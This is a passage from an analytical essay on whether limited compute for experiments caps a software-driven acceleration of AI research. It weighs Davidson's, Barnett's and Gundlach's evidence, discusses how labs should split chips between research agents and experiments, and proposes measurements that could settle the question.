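In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies to this objection in detail. Researchers need experiments, and better software lets them run more on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If the improvement in A also doubles the number of agents, both inputs double, so R doubles too, whatever the value of σ. This removes the ceiling, and research accelerates on fixed chips whenever λ exceeds β, just as it did without the limit.

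This reply fails if experiments need more compute as the largest models grow. Suppose a useful test needs 1 percent of the compute of a full training run. A company with a fixed stock of chips can then run only the same number of those tests, however efficient its software becomes, so compute again limits its experiments.

Davidson answers that such large experiments can't be essential, because they have become scarcer without slowing progress. The computing power used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year and the world's total about 3.3-fold, so the world's chips could do about a third fewer full-size runs each year. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against 0.7, because leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and may have made up for the missing experiments.

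Small experiments have produced important ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 improvements used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. Eight H100 chips would have been enough to develop about half of them. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models, took 4 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 could do in just over a day.

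The computing used to develop such improvements grows about 2.5-fold a year. If Barnett's trend continues, a typical improvement will take 10^24 operations by 2028, or about a month on 1,000 H100s. In 2025, OpenAI used half of its chips for research and development, enough to run about 850 projects of that size at once. But Barnett counted only the experiments in the original papers, leaving out failed attempts and later tests on larger models.

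Companies spend heavily on these other experiments. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest of OpenAI's spending, about $4.5 billion, would have paid for nine more full-size runs or 900 runs at 1 percent of full size, although some of it went to producing training data and to unreleased models. That leaves plenty of room for small tests, but companies probably wouldn't spend this much on experiments if clever researchers could easily do without them.

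### Improvements that depend on scale

Even if small experiments are plentiful, their results may not hold for large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that improvements from 2012 to 2023 increased the efficiency of small training runs less than 100-fold. An earlier study had put the gain at 22,000-fold.

Most of the gap comes from the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the scale of 2023 training runs gives a saving of a factor of about 350. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by changing how they divided compute between larger models and more training text. Together, these two changes account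 for 88 percent of the reconstructed gains on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from using them on ever larger training runs, and that progress would slow if the runs stopped growing. Researchers with few chips would also find it harder to recognise the best ideas, because an idea that greatly improves large models may do little for small ones.

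Gundlach and colleagues' own models had at most 29 million weights, so the factor of 350 is a long extrapolation. They also left out most improvements in training data and everything after 2023. Even so, these small models showed the transformer's lead growing with scale, and agents could look for similar trends by testing each idea at several small sizes. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to do them. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have reason to look for other methods.

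Studies of more modest improvements show both successes and failures. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), starting training with smaller random weights reduced prediction error by 0.05 in a model with 100 million weights, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The researchers traced the problem to two parts of the model's design and restored the gain by changing them. The small test was misleading, but a model hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K2.6 was enough to reveal this. *OmniOpt* (2026) tested two changes to Muon, a method for adjusting weights during training. Both still helped on standard transformers with a billion weights, and they helped most when combined. On another type of model, each helped alone, but their gains no longer added together.

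### Better experiments

More capable researchers may also learn more from each experiment by choosing better ones and stopping hopeless ones early. Davidson notes that the usual estimates of σ, from about 0.45 to 0.87, come from other parts of the economy and measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median guess was six times as fast, which would be impossible with fixed compute if σ were 0.5.

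Claude Opus 5.5's result in TasteVal supports Davidson on this point, because matching experts with 2.3 times less compute is as useful as running 2.3 times as many experiments. A METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe is less encouraging. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. The agents' result comes from a single run.

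Some improvements need hardly any experiments. Nine of the 36 on Barnett's list took negligible compute, often because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and researchers only have to check that the answer is unchanged. Such work can directly increase the number of agents a chip can serve. Its gains are limited, though, because a program that already uses half of a chip's rated speed can become at most twice as fast.

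Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which gives a ceiling of 32 or higher if the weights are equal. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone could improve AI within a year by as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would. His argument against lower ceilings relies partly on a judgement about what an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could achieve, which nobody can test.

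### Dividing chips between agents and experiments

A company with a fixed stock of research chips has to decide how many should run agents. With equal weights and an even split to begin with, the best division is

compute for agents ÷ compute for experiments = n^(σ − 1),

where n is the number of agents a chip can run, relative to the start. The table shows the result once each chip can run 1,000 times as many.

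| Elasticity | Best share of chips for agents |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 97% |

When agents come to need less compute, a company should use the compute it saves to run more experiments if agents and experiments are poor substitutes, but move nearly all its chips to agents if they are good substitutes. The formula leaves out the training of new models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of the feedback loop, leaves the question of how to divide compute among all its uses to future research.

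Inference Magazine's rule that a lab should run no agents until the agents have better ideas than its best people seems too strict. At the end of 2025, 1 percent of OpenAI's research and development chips was about 8,500 H100-equivalents. At 1 to 5 agents per GB300, those chips could run 3,400 to 17,000 agents, though older chips would run fewer. If compute has a weight of two thirds in research progress, taking that 1 percent from experiments slows research by about 0.7 percent. The agents could easily make up for that by writing code and catching failed runs, even if they had no original ideas.

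OpenAI seems to find the exchange worthwhile. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the share of its research compute that runs coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold in the six months to July. The share must have started below 1 percent, and OpenAI didn't publish its current level. The increase isn't good evidence of a high elasticity, because the agents also became able to do work they couldn't do before.

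### What more chips add

New chips raise the ceiling. R doubles when both inputs double, so a company that triples its compute for experiments also triples its ceiling, for example from 2 to 6. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

If research stays close to its ceiling, the supply of chips sets the long-run pace. When compute for experiments grows 2.5-fold a year, software efficiency eventually grows by a factor of

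2.5^(λ ÷ β)

each year. With the ratio at 1.2, the central estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, that is threefold a year. Agents would give research a one-time boost, and after that it could speed up further only if the supply of chips grew faster. Better models can help bring that about by earning money for more chips, but factories and power connections make this a slower loop than one that needs only software.

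### Evidence that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate relies on shaky data and assumptions, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to their research teams. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

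However, doubling the researchers would reveal little about the ceiling. In the first table, doubling the agents makes research 1.33 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.41 times as fast at 1, a difference too small to measure reliably. A company can't hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but it could give a team 100 times as many agents. Research would then be about 2 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5, 5 times at 0.8 and 10 times at 1.

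Everyday research would also provide clues about whether scarce compute puts a low ceiling on the acceleration. A low ceiling becomes less likely if improvements found on small models keep working on the largest ones, or if progress continues at a company whose chip supply has stopped growing. It becomes more likely if agents' proposals pile up while they wait for chips, or if companies cut the share of compute that runs agents as agents get cheaper.

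Cunningham and colleagues also try to avoid the question of σ by estimating how much research speeds up as models improve. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that research effort has to double for the next doubling to come as quickly, because both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. To keep up that pace, each point must add about 15 percent to research effort.

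Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's researchers reported in a survey that Claude has made them four times as productive since then. Even if they are right, that is only 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about half, too little to sustain the acceleration without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high but that the gain per point is rising. They found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running agents for research, which a better estimate would require.
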